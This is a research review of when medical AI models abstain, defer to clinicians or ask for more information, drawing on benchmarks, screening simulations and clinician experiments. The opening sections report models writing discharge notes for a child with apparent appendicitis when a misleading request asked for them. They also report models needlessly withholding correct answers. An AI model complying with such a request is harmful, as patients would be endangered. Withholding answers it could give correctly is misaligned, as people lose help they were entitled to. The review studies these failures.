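Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the exam questions and best on the misleading requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the exam questions with the usual prompt but was second worst on the HealthBench conversations. A hospital that chose a model by its exam abstention rate could therefore end up with one that does poorly on other tasks. Newer models have since been released, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

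One of the misleading requests described a five-year-old with three days of pain in the lower right abdomen, fever and other signs of appendicitis. It asked for notes discharging the child with antibiotics and a follow-up the next morning. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the discharge under both prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. Lack of medical knowledge does not explain the failure of a model that sometimes names appendicitis as the likely diagnosis and still writes the discharge notes.

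On the HealthBench conversations, the models held back much more often when danger was obvious. When a question lacked important details, they answered too soon in 5% to 36% of cases if it described something urgent, and in 73% to 96% if it seemed harmless.

The second range may overstate the harm. In one example, a patient asked about recurrent hand tremors, and Grok 3 listed possible causes and gave interim advice before recommending follow-up care. Other language models scored the replies and counted this one as answering too soon, though many patients would find it useful. Handler and colleagues acknowledge that these models may miss nuances a clinician would catch.

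### Withholding answers that were right

A model that declined every question would pass every test in which the correct answer is missing, but it would be useless. Researchers therefore also need to count the correct answers that a model withholds.

With the safety prompt, four of the five models lost an average of only one percentage point of accuracy on exam questions that still had a right answer. Grok 3, which had the largest drop in unwarranted answers, lost more. When HealthBench conversations contained enough information for a direct answer, the models asked for clarification or escalated the case only 3.5% of the time, with or without the safety prompt.

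Smaller models can abstain too often. In the tests by Machcha and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B got 46% of the original AMBOSS questions right when reasoning step by step. With an option to abstain, it declined 56% of the same questions and got only 25% of the total right. If its remaining answers did not change, about 37% of the answers it withheld would have been correct. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose to 57%, but missing information had little effect on how often it abstained. Removing the key fact raised its abstention rate only from 56% to 66%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt lowered the rate on complete questions to 17%.

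Some abstentions may not reflect uncertainty. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports tests of three models on true-or-false reasoning questions. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third choice, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points, which suggests that more than half of the abstentions replaced correct answers. Replacing "Unknown" with a random, unrelated word had a similar effect, so the models were probably reacting to the extra choice rather than to doubt about the answer.

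The same change had hardly any effect on MedQA, so developers cannot assume that an abstention rate measured on one type of question will hold for another. A hospital that asks its model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient meets the criteria for a drug, might find that the model abstains far more often than it did on exam questions.

### Asking for information instead of deferring

A benchmark with a single "abstain" option does not distinguish cases that need another blood result from cases that need a specialist. Yang and Wu (2026) separated the two kinds of case in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* by letting models name a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information, or hand the case to a clinician.

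They took 50 synthetic patients with 49 different conditions and revealed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of each patient's record, which made 200 test cases. The models did not know how much of the record they were seeing. A model that chose to ask then saw a list of the unanswered questions and picked one. The answer came from the patient's record, and the model had to diagnose or defer. The three models behaved very differently on the same cases:

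| Model | Diagnosed | Asked | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21% | 25.5% |

At least two of the three models disagreed on 137 of the 200 cases. If a hospital replaced GPT with Gemini, referrals would fall from about one case in four to one in 67, even with the same patients. The models' settings also differed, because Yang and Wu switched off GPT's extended reasoning and left the other two at their defaults. The dataset records the diagnosis but not the best action, so it cannot show which model was right to ask or defer.

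For Qwen, Yang and Wu also ran a version with only two actions, diagnose or abstain. The comparison does not favour asking:

| Outcome for Qwen, 200 cases | Two actions | Three actions |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

The third action led to a right diagnosis or a referral in 14 of the 32 cases that Qwen had got wrong. It also lost 43 of the 105 correct diagnoses and introduced at least 12 new errors. Coverage fell from 68.5% to 54%, and selective risk, which abstaining should lower, rose from 23% to 28%. Qwen gave 29 fewer diagnoses but made only two fewer errors, whereas withholding 29 of its original diagnoses at random would have removed about seven. With only 50 patients, the change in errors could be due to chance, but there is no sign here that the extra action made Qwen safer.

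With the complete record, Qwen made two errors in 50 cases, down from nine. In 25 of the 50 cases, however, it output a request for more information when none was left, and the process ended without a diagnosis or a referral. In a clinic, someone would have to notice that the request could not be met and take over the case.

Qwen also gained little from choosing its own questions. Yang and Wu compared the item it picked with one drawn at random from the same record. Qwen diagnosed 68% of patients after seeing the item it picked and 57% after seeing a random one. Of those diagnoses, 65% were right with picked items and 67% with random ones. Picking the item seems to have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis but no more accurate, though Yang and Wu consider even the increase in diagnoses inconclusive.

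This fits an earlier result from MediQ, a 2024 benchmark in which a model can question a simulated patient. Directly prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. Asking is still an attractive alternative to deferring because it can resolve a case without a specialist. But a model has to know what to ask and when to stop, and these tests give little evidence that models can do either just because they are told to ask questions.

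### When to name a diagnosis during a conversation

In an ambulance, information arrives whether or not the software requests it, so the decision is when to give a diagnosis. In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) trained a small language model to follow the conversation between the crew, the patient and bystanders. After every two utterances, the model outputs either a diagnosis or "defer", which means waiting for more evidence while the crew keeps working.

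Recorded conversations come with a final diagnosis but do not show when it first became clear. Ge and colleagues estimated that moment as follows:

1. Train a model to diagnose from complete conversations.
2. Cut each training conversation off after every two utterances and have the model make eight guesses at each cut.
3. Find the first cut, after the opening exchanges, from which at least six of the eight guesses are right all the way to the end.
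4. Retrain the model on the text from that point onwards and repeat, as long as the estimated moment keeps getting earlier and accuracy does not fall.

They then trained the final model to output "defer" before the estimated moment and the diagnosis after it. A further stage of training rewarded whole sequences of decisions. The model earned 1 point if its first diagnosis was right, lost 4.5 if it was wrong and lost 1.5 if it never gave one. By the same reasoning as in Chow's rule, under these scores alone a diagnosis is worthwhile when its probability of being right, p, satisfies p − 4.5(1 − p) > −1.5, or p above about 55%. Other rewards discouraged delay and encouraged the model to stay with a correct diagnosis.

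Ge and colleagues tested the system on 60 transcribed ambulance simulations and on 69 conversations from exams in which doctors practise taking a patient's history. They compared it with two much larger models that they prompted but did not train.

| | First diagnosis right, ambulance | Errors after first diagnosis, ambulance | First diagnosis right, history-taking | Errors after first diagnosis, history-taking |
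|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoC | 76.7% | 16.4% | 51.2% | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.8% | 17.9% | 53.6% | 52.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 75.0% | 18.1% | 48.8% | 53.9% |

On average, DoC gave its first diagnosis 22% of the way through ambulance conversations and 38.5% of the way through history-taking conversations. Training a small model for the task brought its performance close to that of much larger models, but about half of its first diagnoses in the history-taking conversations were wrong.

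To check the deferrals, Ge and colleagues made each model give a diagnosis at every point, even where it had waited. They counted a decision as correct if the model answered when its diagnosis was right or waited when it was wrong, so waiting with the right diagnosis was an error. In the ambulance simulations, DoC was correct 79% of the time and Claude Opus 5 78%. In the history-taking conversations, the figures were 62% and 56%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol, which date from July and September 2026, are the newest models in any of these tests, but they ran with extended reasoning switched off and might do better with it on.

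An emergency medical technician also diagnosed the 60 ambulance cases from the transcripts, seeing the same text as the model at each step. The technician's first diagnosis was right in 68% of cases, compared with 75% for DoC. By the end of the conversations, the technician was right in 90% of cases and DoC in 80%.

The technician then reviewed DoC's output for each case, knowing the correct diagnosis, and rated it helpful in 35 cases, neutral in five and harmful in 20. Wrong diagnoses accounted for 11 of the 25 neutral or harmful ratings. In the other 14 cases, the model gave its diagnosis at the wrong time, never gave one, or changed it after committing to one. No crew had used the system during the simulations, so the ratings are one person's judgement of how it might have affected care.

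## Simulations that pair a model with clinicians' past decisions

Hospitals A and B in the earlier example used the same model, but only Hospital A gained from it, because the clinicians at the two hospitals got different patients wrong. A real hospital can find out which of the two it resembles if its archive holds both the clinicians' original decisions and the eventual diagnoses. The method has four steps:

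1. Collect old cases with a recorded human decision and a known outcome.
2. Run the model on every case.
3. Use the model's answer where it is confident and the recorded human decision everywhere else.
4. Count the errors of this imaginary team and compare them with those of the model alone and the clinicians alone.

These simulations put no patient at risk and can cover tens of thousands of cases. Most concern breast screening, where many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram and keep both opinions. The simulations from before 2025 provided the basis for later trials in live screening.

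### Two thresholds for mammograms

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated decision referral with records from an archive of about 1.2 million examinations from Germany's national screening programme. They tested the model on 21,667 examinations from the six sites that had supplied its training data and on 82,851 from two other sites.

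The model gives each examination a score from 0 to 1. An examination that scores below a lower threshold counts as normal. One that scores above an upper threshold counts as suspicious, a step Leibig and colleagues call the safety net. For scores in between, the simulation uses one radiologist's recorded decision. Leibig and colleagues set the thresholds on separate data so that 97% of cancers scored above the lower one and 98% of healthy women scored below the upper one.

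The table shows the results at the two new sites. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women cleared.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Scans the software correctly clears alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Both, main thresholds | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, software clears more and warns less | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
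| Both, software clears less and warns more | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The model alone had lower sensitivity and specificity than a radiologist. With the main thresholds, the combination exceeded a radiologist's sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0. The last two rows show that other thresholds trade sensitivity against specificity, so a screening programme would have to decide how many needless recalls it would accept to find one more cancer.

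### How a weaker reader can improve the result

The model alone has to decide every scan, including those with middling scores, while the combination uses it only at the extremes. The published figures allow a rough reconstruction. If 3% of cancers at the new sites scored below the lower threshold, as planned, the misses per 1,000 cancers divide like this:

| | Model's misses | Radiologist's misses |
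|---|---|---|
| Scans the software decides | 30 | 56 |
| Scans it refers | 124 | 72 |
| All scans | 154 | 128 |

The team misses 102 (30 + 72). As in the example of Hospital A, but here with real data, the model does much worse than the radiologist on the referred scans and better on the rest. The radiologist reads the referred scans, so the model's errors on them don't affect the team's results. False alarms follow the same pattern, with 87 per 1,000 healthy women for the model alone, 66 for the radiologist and 57 for the team.

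A programme with two readers would gain less than the results suggest. The archive included only cancers that the programme had found, so any cancer that the software added to one radiologist's total had already been caught by the other. The simulation therefore shows that the software could improve one reader's work and reduce their workload, but not that the programme would find more cancers. Vara, which makes the software, funded the study and employed several of its authors. The software was later used this way in PRAIM, a study of live screening in Germany.

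### Learning where clinicians do better

Leibig and colleagues chose their thresholds by trying out different pairs. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) explains how CoDoC, the system mentioned earlier, learns when to defer. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. For each past case, CoDoC needs only the model's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. It does not use the image or change the model, so a hospital could add it to a product that the hospital cannot retrain.

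For each possible score, CoDoC estimates whether deferring would do more good than harm. Suppose that the score is low enough for the model to say "no disease". Deferring helps if the patient is ill and the clinician notices, and does harm if the patient is healthy and the clinician raises a false alarm. If λ is the weight that a hospital gives to sensitivity, the advantage of deferring at that score is

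λ × (share of ill patients who have this score and whom clinicians catch) − (1 − λ) × (share of healthy patients who have this score and whom clinicians wrongly recall)

The system defers if the result is positive. Suppose λ is 0.5, 3% of all cancers have scores around 0.2 and were caught by the clinician, and 1% of healthy women have such scores and were wrongly recalled. The advantage is 1.5 − 0.5, or 1 percentage point, so CoDoC defers. Near a score of zero, the shares might be 0.2% and 1.5%. The advantage is then negative, so CoDoC keeps the model's negative prediction. A similar calculation applies to scores at which the model predicts disease.

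These shares are hard to estimate when the archive contains few cancers, and many pairs of thresholds may then fit the past cases equally well. CoDoC narrows the choice by smoothing the estimates across neighbouring scores. With plenty of data, CoDoC gave almost the same results as the approach of Leibig and colleagues, but it did better on an American dataset that had only 26 cancers to learn from.

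The main test used mammograms of 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months, at two English centres. In England two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third opinion can settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC deferring to that process, set for fewer recalls | 68.3% | 96.9% |
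| CoDoC deferring to that process, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC deferring to one radiologist, set for fewer recalls | 64.4% | 96.5% |

Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than the standard process, with no drop in cancers detected. Reading work fell by 66%, from 2.1 to 0.7 readings per woman. The specificities in the preprint imply a smaller cut in false positives, about 20%, and total recalls fell by 15%, from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. That would still be a considerable improvement on two radiologists, a harder standard to beat than the single reader in the German study.

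The preprint also says that CoDoC with a single radiologist was more accurate than the standard process while using only 15% of one reader's time. Its figures do not support this. Specificity was slightly higher, but sensitivity was about three percentage points lower, which means missing about 13 more of the 414 cancers.

Results also varied between groups of women. CoDoC did not receive the women's ages, but it deferred more often for those over 70, for whom the model raised more false alarms than radiologists did. The extra deferrals recovered much of the lost specificity, but the combination did not outperform the radiologist in that group.

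### When deferring cannot help

Dvijotham and colleagues also applied CoDoC to five commercial programs that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. The data came from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, all of whom had a laboratory test for the disease. For three of the programs, deferring some X-rays to radiologists cut false positives by 5% to 15% and left sensitivity almost unchanged. Deferral did not significantly improve results for the two most accurate programs.

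To find out whether a better rule would have helped, the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by allowing it up to ten separate ranges of scores in which to defer and training it on the same patients they used to test it. Even then, it hardly improved on the two programs. The programs still made some errors, but their scores did not identify a group of patients on whom radiologists did better. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it pays for a referral system. The check covers only rules based on the model's score, so a rule that also used the image or the patient's history might still identify such a group.

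*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, by Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), also found little gain from combining the model with radiologists. The study used a similar method to grade liver scarring on CT scans, and the system left 74% to 92% of cases to the model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the combination scored 0.92 at the main hospital, compared with 0.91 for the radiologists' reports and 0.90 for the model. At one outside hospital, the combination only matched the radiologists.

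### Simulations without recorded clinicians

Some simulations have no human decisions to draw on. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, for example, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) trained 50 networks for each of four diagnostic tasks. Another network then used the 50 predictions, and a measure of their uncertainty, to decide which patients to defer. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a system finds most of the ill patients and most of its positive diagnoses are right.

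| Diagnosis | F1 if the model answers everyone | F1 on the patients it keeps | Patients deferred | Deferred by an older method for the same F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.74 | 0.88 | 38% | 55% |
| Any long-term illness | 0.70 | 0.82 | 49% | 54% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.84 | 0.96 | 36% | 69% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.63 | 0.84 | 51% | 75% |

Using uncertainty reduced referrals, but clinicians would still have to assess between a third and a half of the patients. On both X-ray tasks, all 50 networks agreed on the diagnosis of every image, whether or not it was correct, so a rule that deferred only when they disagreed would never have deferred anyone.

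Liu and colleagues also calculated a score for all patients together by assuming that clinicians diagnose every deferred patient correctly, so deferring can never lower this score. Only the results for patients the system kept are real evidence. For heart attacks, the system was right about 90% of those patients, and perfect clinicians would bring overall accuracy to about 94%. If clinicians were right about 80% of the deferred patients, overall accuracy would be 86%.

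### A Dutch simulation with a separate uncertainty score

In the German study, a score near 0 or 1 counted as confident. Because wrong predictions can also get confident scores, Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center calculated uncertainty separately from the score. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes their simulation on 41,469 Dutch examinations. They used half to set the thresholds and half to test them. The simulation used the model's decision when the model was certain and the recorded decision of two radiologists when it was not.

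The software decided 38% of examinations alone. The simulated programme found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read every examination, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 instead of 23.9. The model alone was less sensitive than a single radiologist, according to AJMC, a managed care journal. Here too, a weaker reader could take over part of the work. The half of the data used for testing contained fewer than 200 cancers, too few to rule out a small drop in cancer detection.

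About 19% of the recalls came from the software alone. Verboom suggests radiologists might check these as well, since most women want at least one radiologist to look at their mammogram. The model's predictions were more often uncertain for younger women with dense breasts, so these women would benefit least from faster reading.

A 2026 meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, combined simulations with trials. Designs in which software clears or refers scans cut radiologists' initial readings by 44% to 70% and recalls by an average of 11%. When software replaced one of two readers, the change in recalls ranged from a 20% fall to a 90% rise. Letting software decide only the clear cases seems safer, at least for healthy women.

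### Do clinicians behave as if the AI did not exist?

A recorded decision shows what a radiologist did with no AI involved. Leibig and colleagues treated the software's confident answers as final, which avoided guessing how radiologists would react to them. In the product they describe, however, radiologists could overrule the software. They would see a prefilled normal report for each scan it cleared, and a warning if they passed a scan it had classified as suspicious.

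Radiologists could improve on the simulated result by overruling the software when it is wrong, but if they dismissed a correct warning, they could miss a cancer that the simulation counts as found. All the extra cancers in the simulation come from correct warnings, because clearing a scan cannot find a cancer. If radiologists dismissed half of the correct warnings about cancers they had missed, the gain would shrink from 2.6 points to at most 1.3.

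Radiologists may also read a referred scan differently if they know the software's prediction was uncertain, even when they cannot see the software's score. In the experiment on breathing failure described earlier, a similar message changed how clinicians treated patients.

Researchers can include such reactions in a simulation. Frazer (2024) compared several ways of combining AI with breast screening and included automation bias. The bias made results worse when several radiologists read each mammogram but better when only one did. This is probably because a second opinion is useful only if it is independent, while a lone reader can gain from following a good model. Records of AI-assisted readings, like those Sun and colleagues used, remove some of the guesswork about how clinicians respond to AI.

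### Reading only the hard cases

Simulations also assume that radiologists would make the same decision about a scan whatever else was in the queue. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this with 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Over nine months, they added these to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that about 1% of the mammograms in the queue showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session and missed 12%. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, though that difference could be due to chance.

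Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a larger shift. They gave radiologists 758 Swedish mammograms without saying that half were from women with cancer. In the original screening, radiologists had found 61% of these cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. The study's radiologists found 81% and cleared only 67%.

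Neither study isolates the effect of the queue. Radiologists in a laboratory know that no patient will suffer from a needless recall, and those in the Swedish study had not done the original screening and could not see earlier images. Still, both studies suggest that people flag more scans when cancer is common. If referral concentrates cancers in the queue, radiologists would probably find more cancers than a simulation predicts and also recall more healthy women.

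The design determines how much abstention concentrates cancers in the examinations left to radiologists. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* reports simulations on 122,969 Norwegian examinations, including one in which the software cleared the less suspicious half. That would double the share of cancers among the rest from about 0.6% to 1.2%. Software that also decides the obvious cancers may not concentrate them at all. The Dutch simulation found 8.6 cancers per 1,000 uncertain examinations and 9.8 per 1,000 certain ones. These shares are far below the 50% in the experiments, so the shift in real screening would probably be much smaller.

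An unbalanced queue can also have the opposite effect. In a user study reported in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), people were less accurate on whichever kind of case made up most of their queue. After a long run of identical answers, they were more likely to switch to a wrong one, perhaps because the run seemed suspicious. Because the evidence is mixed, researchers cannot correct the simulated results by a fixed amount.

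Workload also affects radiologists' accuracy. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which the share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammograms. A radiologist who reads 40 scans instead of 100 might therefore do better than the records suggest, unless the hospital fills the spare time with more scans or the hard scans are more tiring. Changes in accuracy over a working week may matter less. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) took the pattern of these changes from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. When scaled to a realistic range of accuracy, the changes were too small to alter which cases a system should defer, so the researchers had to exaggerate them for their experiments.

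### Who decided which women had cancer

These simulations take the true diagnosis from archived records, but that diagnosis often depends on the same decisions the simulation is meant to evaluate. In breast screening, doctors perform a biopsy mainly when a radiologist has recalled the woman, so a cancer that only the software would have detected may never be recorded.

Suppose ten women have cancer, and the radiologists and the software each find seven of the cancers, six of them the same. If the archive includes only cancers found at screening, the radiologists score seven out of seven and the software six out of seven, although they are equally good. Leibig and colleagues used an archive of this kind, in which two radiologists together find 100% of cancers by definition. In the English data, which also included cancers discovered over the next 39 months, two radiologists found 67.6%.

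Longer follow-up reduces the bias, but researchers must still decide which cancers to count as found. In the Norwegian simulation, the original screening had found cancer in 0.61% of examinations. When the software cleared the less suspicious half, the rate fell to 0.60%. But the software had also flagged some women whose cancers had appeared only between screening rounds. Counting those cancers as found raised the rate to as much as 0.63%, slightly above the original. This figure is a best case, because further tests at the time of screening might not have found those cancers.

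In live screening, women the software flags can have those tests. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study in which radiologists read only about a third of examinations. Cancer detection and recalls both rose by about 15%.

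## Experiments with clinicians who are told the system has abstained

Researchers can test whether clinicians decide withheld cases as they would without AI by comparing their decisions when they see wrong predictions, when the system withholds those predictions, and when they have no AI.

Jabbour led an experiment on the harm done by wrong predictions, published in *JAMA* in 2023. In it, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure (sudden breathing failure). Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, reports that systematically biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from its unaided level. About half of the clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used, but this recovered little of the loss. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact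 of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that predictions from a standard model, shown with such explanations, raised accuracy by 4.4 points.

Physicians with some training in AI also follow wrong advice. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Bihorac describes one case, in which a woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that got worse during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The altered suggestion was ALS, and it cited a muscle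 test that was not in the information the physicians received.

Physicians offered flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered accurate ones. Their top diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than these averages suggest. Every participant took the course and had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped or whether flawed advice was worse than none.

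The harm from wrong suggestions varies widely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

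Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* were much harder to sway. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases. The advice therefore corrected 139 wrong answers and made 82 correct answers wrong. Withholding only the wrong advice could have prevented up to 82 errors, but withholding all of it would have left the dermatologists with 57 fewer correct answers.

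### Hiding the wrong predictions

Jabbour and colleagues used acute respiratory failure again in their 2025 experiment on abstention. They wrote 45 cases from real patients' records. At least four physicians had reviewed each record to decide whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

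A model gave every patient a score from 0 to 100 for each condition, for a total of 135 predictions. Jabbour and colleagues classified 28 of these, for 23 patients, as potentially harmful. The model's average accuracy was about 10% on those 28 and 91% on the other 107.

Each of the 259 clinicians completed nine cases:

1. They diagnosed and treated three patients without AI.
2. They read an introduction to the AI tool. Those who would see abstentions also had to confirm that a deferral told them nothing about whether the patient had the condition.
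3. They diagnosed and treated six more patients in random order. Three of these patients had at least one of the 28 harmful predictions.

For the last six cases, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw every score. The other 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of each harmful prediction, but still saw the other scores. A clinician in this second group might see a high score for heart failure, a low one for COPD and the message instead of a score for pneumonia.

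The table covers only treatment decisions about conditions for which the prediction was harmful.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Wrong prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negative rate (condition left untreated) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positive rate (treated without the condition) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions prevented nearly all of the extra unnecessary treatment they caused, but none of the extra missed treatment. When predictions were withheld, false negatives were significantly more common than with no AI (42% versus 31%). Accuracy was also lower (55% versus 62%), but that difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy was 50% when clinicians saw the wrong predictions, but Jabbour and colleagues did not report a test comparing this with the 55% when predictions were withheld, so the improvement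 could be due to chance.

### What the extra missed treatments mean

Suppose a system defers on treatment decisions for 200 patients, 100 of whom have the condition. At the rates in the table, clinicians without AI would leave 31 of those 100 untreated, and clinicians who see the message would leave 42. The 11 additional patients might include someone with pneumonia who gets no antibiotics. Unnecessary treatments would hardly change, at 40 without AI and 41 with the message, so the additional missed cases would not be offset by less overtreatment.

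For a hospital that already shows its clinicians every prediction, however, deferring would prevent 14 unnecessary treatments and add one missed treatment, an increase well within the margin of error. Such a hospital has some reason to withhold wrong predictions, if it can identify them. But Jabbour and colleagues note that in acute respiratory failure, missed treatment may do more harm than unnecessary treatment, and deferring did not reduce missed treatment.

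For a hospital that has no AI, the predictions an abstaining system shows must make up for the harm done by its deferrals. In the experiment, the system could withhold 28 of 135 predictions, or 21%. If accuracy falls by 7 percentage points on those decisions, it must rise by about 2 points on the other 79% to break even. That seems achievable, given the 4.4-point gain from a standard model in the 2023 experiment. But breaking even on accuracy could still leave more patients untreated if the gains came from avoiding unnecessary treatment.

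In the experiment, deferral led to fewer errors than showing clinicians the wrong predictions, but more than having no AI. Nearly all the errors it removed were unnecessary treatments. The experiment therefore only partly supports Tang and Chen, who cite it as evidence that deferral moves errors elsewhere instead of removing them.

### Why clinicians might treat fewer patients

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may take a deferral to mean that the model found no sign of the condition, even though they had all confirmed that it did not mean this. Or they may show availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely when it comes to mind easily. A doctor who sees a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia may treat the heart failure and think less about pneumonia. An experiment could separate these explanations by hiding all three scores for some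 patients, so that no visible score draws the doctor's attention to one condition over another.

Both explanations imply that clinicians become less inclined to treat the hidden condition, which should also reduce unnecessary treatment. Among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, the false positive rate fell from 36% without AI to 28% with the message. Among physicians, it rose slightly, from 40% to 43%, and the false negative rate rose from 32% to 43%. The physicians' results look more like a general loss of accuracy than a reluctance to treat, but the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish between the two.

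Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the system abstained. The average rating on a four-point scale was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with every prediction shown and 1.27 with abstention. The message may have made them more careful, but that did not prevent the missed treatments.

The effect may depend on experience with clinical decision support tools. Jabbour and colleagues compared the 78 clinicians who had used one at work with the 181 who had not.

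| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Wrong prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with experience | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| Accuracy, without experience | 64% | 52% | 55% |
| False negative rate, with experience | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| False negative rate, without experience | 30% | 43% | 43% |

Abstention worked almost as its advocates intend for clinicians who reported experience with decision support tools. Their accuracy returned to its unaided level, and their false negative rate was only 2 points higher than without AI. They may have learned from using such tools what a missing prediction means. Jabbour and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory and did not test it for statistical significance. The experienced group was also older and included more men and more physicians. Being a physician probably doesn't explain the result, because physicians as a whole missed more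 treatments when the system abstained. It is also unclear how much experience the group had with AI, because the survey asked about "a clinical decision support tool", which could include a simple drug alert.

### How far the result applies to real hospitals

Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, and also hid a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect abstention rule. This let them study clinicians' reactions separately from the quality of the rule. A real system doesn't have the true diagnosis, so it hides many more correct predictions. The Serengeti model, for instance, was right about more than half of the photographs it deferred.

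A rule like that could do more harm than good. Suppose half of the hidden predictions are correct, and the message always leaves clinicians 7 points below their unaided accuracy. Hiding the wrong predictions raises accuracy on those decisions by 5 points, as in the experiment. If seeing a correct prediction would at least have kept clinicians at their unaided level, hiding it lowers accuracy by 7 points or more. Across all the decisions with hidden predictions, accuracy then falls by at least one point on average.

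Another weakness is that the three cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or loss of interest later in the survey could look like an effect of the AI. Order cannot explain the difference between the two groups with AI, because both did the cases in the same sequence. But it could explain part of the rise in false negatives from 31% to 42%, the experiment's main finding. A group that did all nine cases without AI would have shown how much performance changes over the survey. The 2023 experiment also began with its cases without AI (Physician's Weekly, 2023).

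The clinicians completed the survey online, in a median time of about 20 minutes, and no real patient depended on their answers. On a ward, a doctor who is unsure about pneumonia can order another test, ask a colleague or start antibiotics a few hours later, so some of the missed treatments might only be delayed. But hospital staff may be busier than the volunteers, and they may never have to confirm that they understand what a deferral means. The experiment therefore gives good reason to expect that clinicians react to abstention, but it is a much weaker guide to how many patients would go untreated.

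### A task in which the message helped

In the wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues, volunteers were more accurate when the screen showed a deferral. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the volunteers concentrated harder because they inferred that these photographs were difficult. Two experts who worked with the photographs also did better when they knew about the deferral, although the other effects differed between them.

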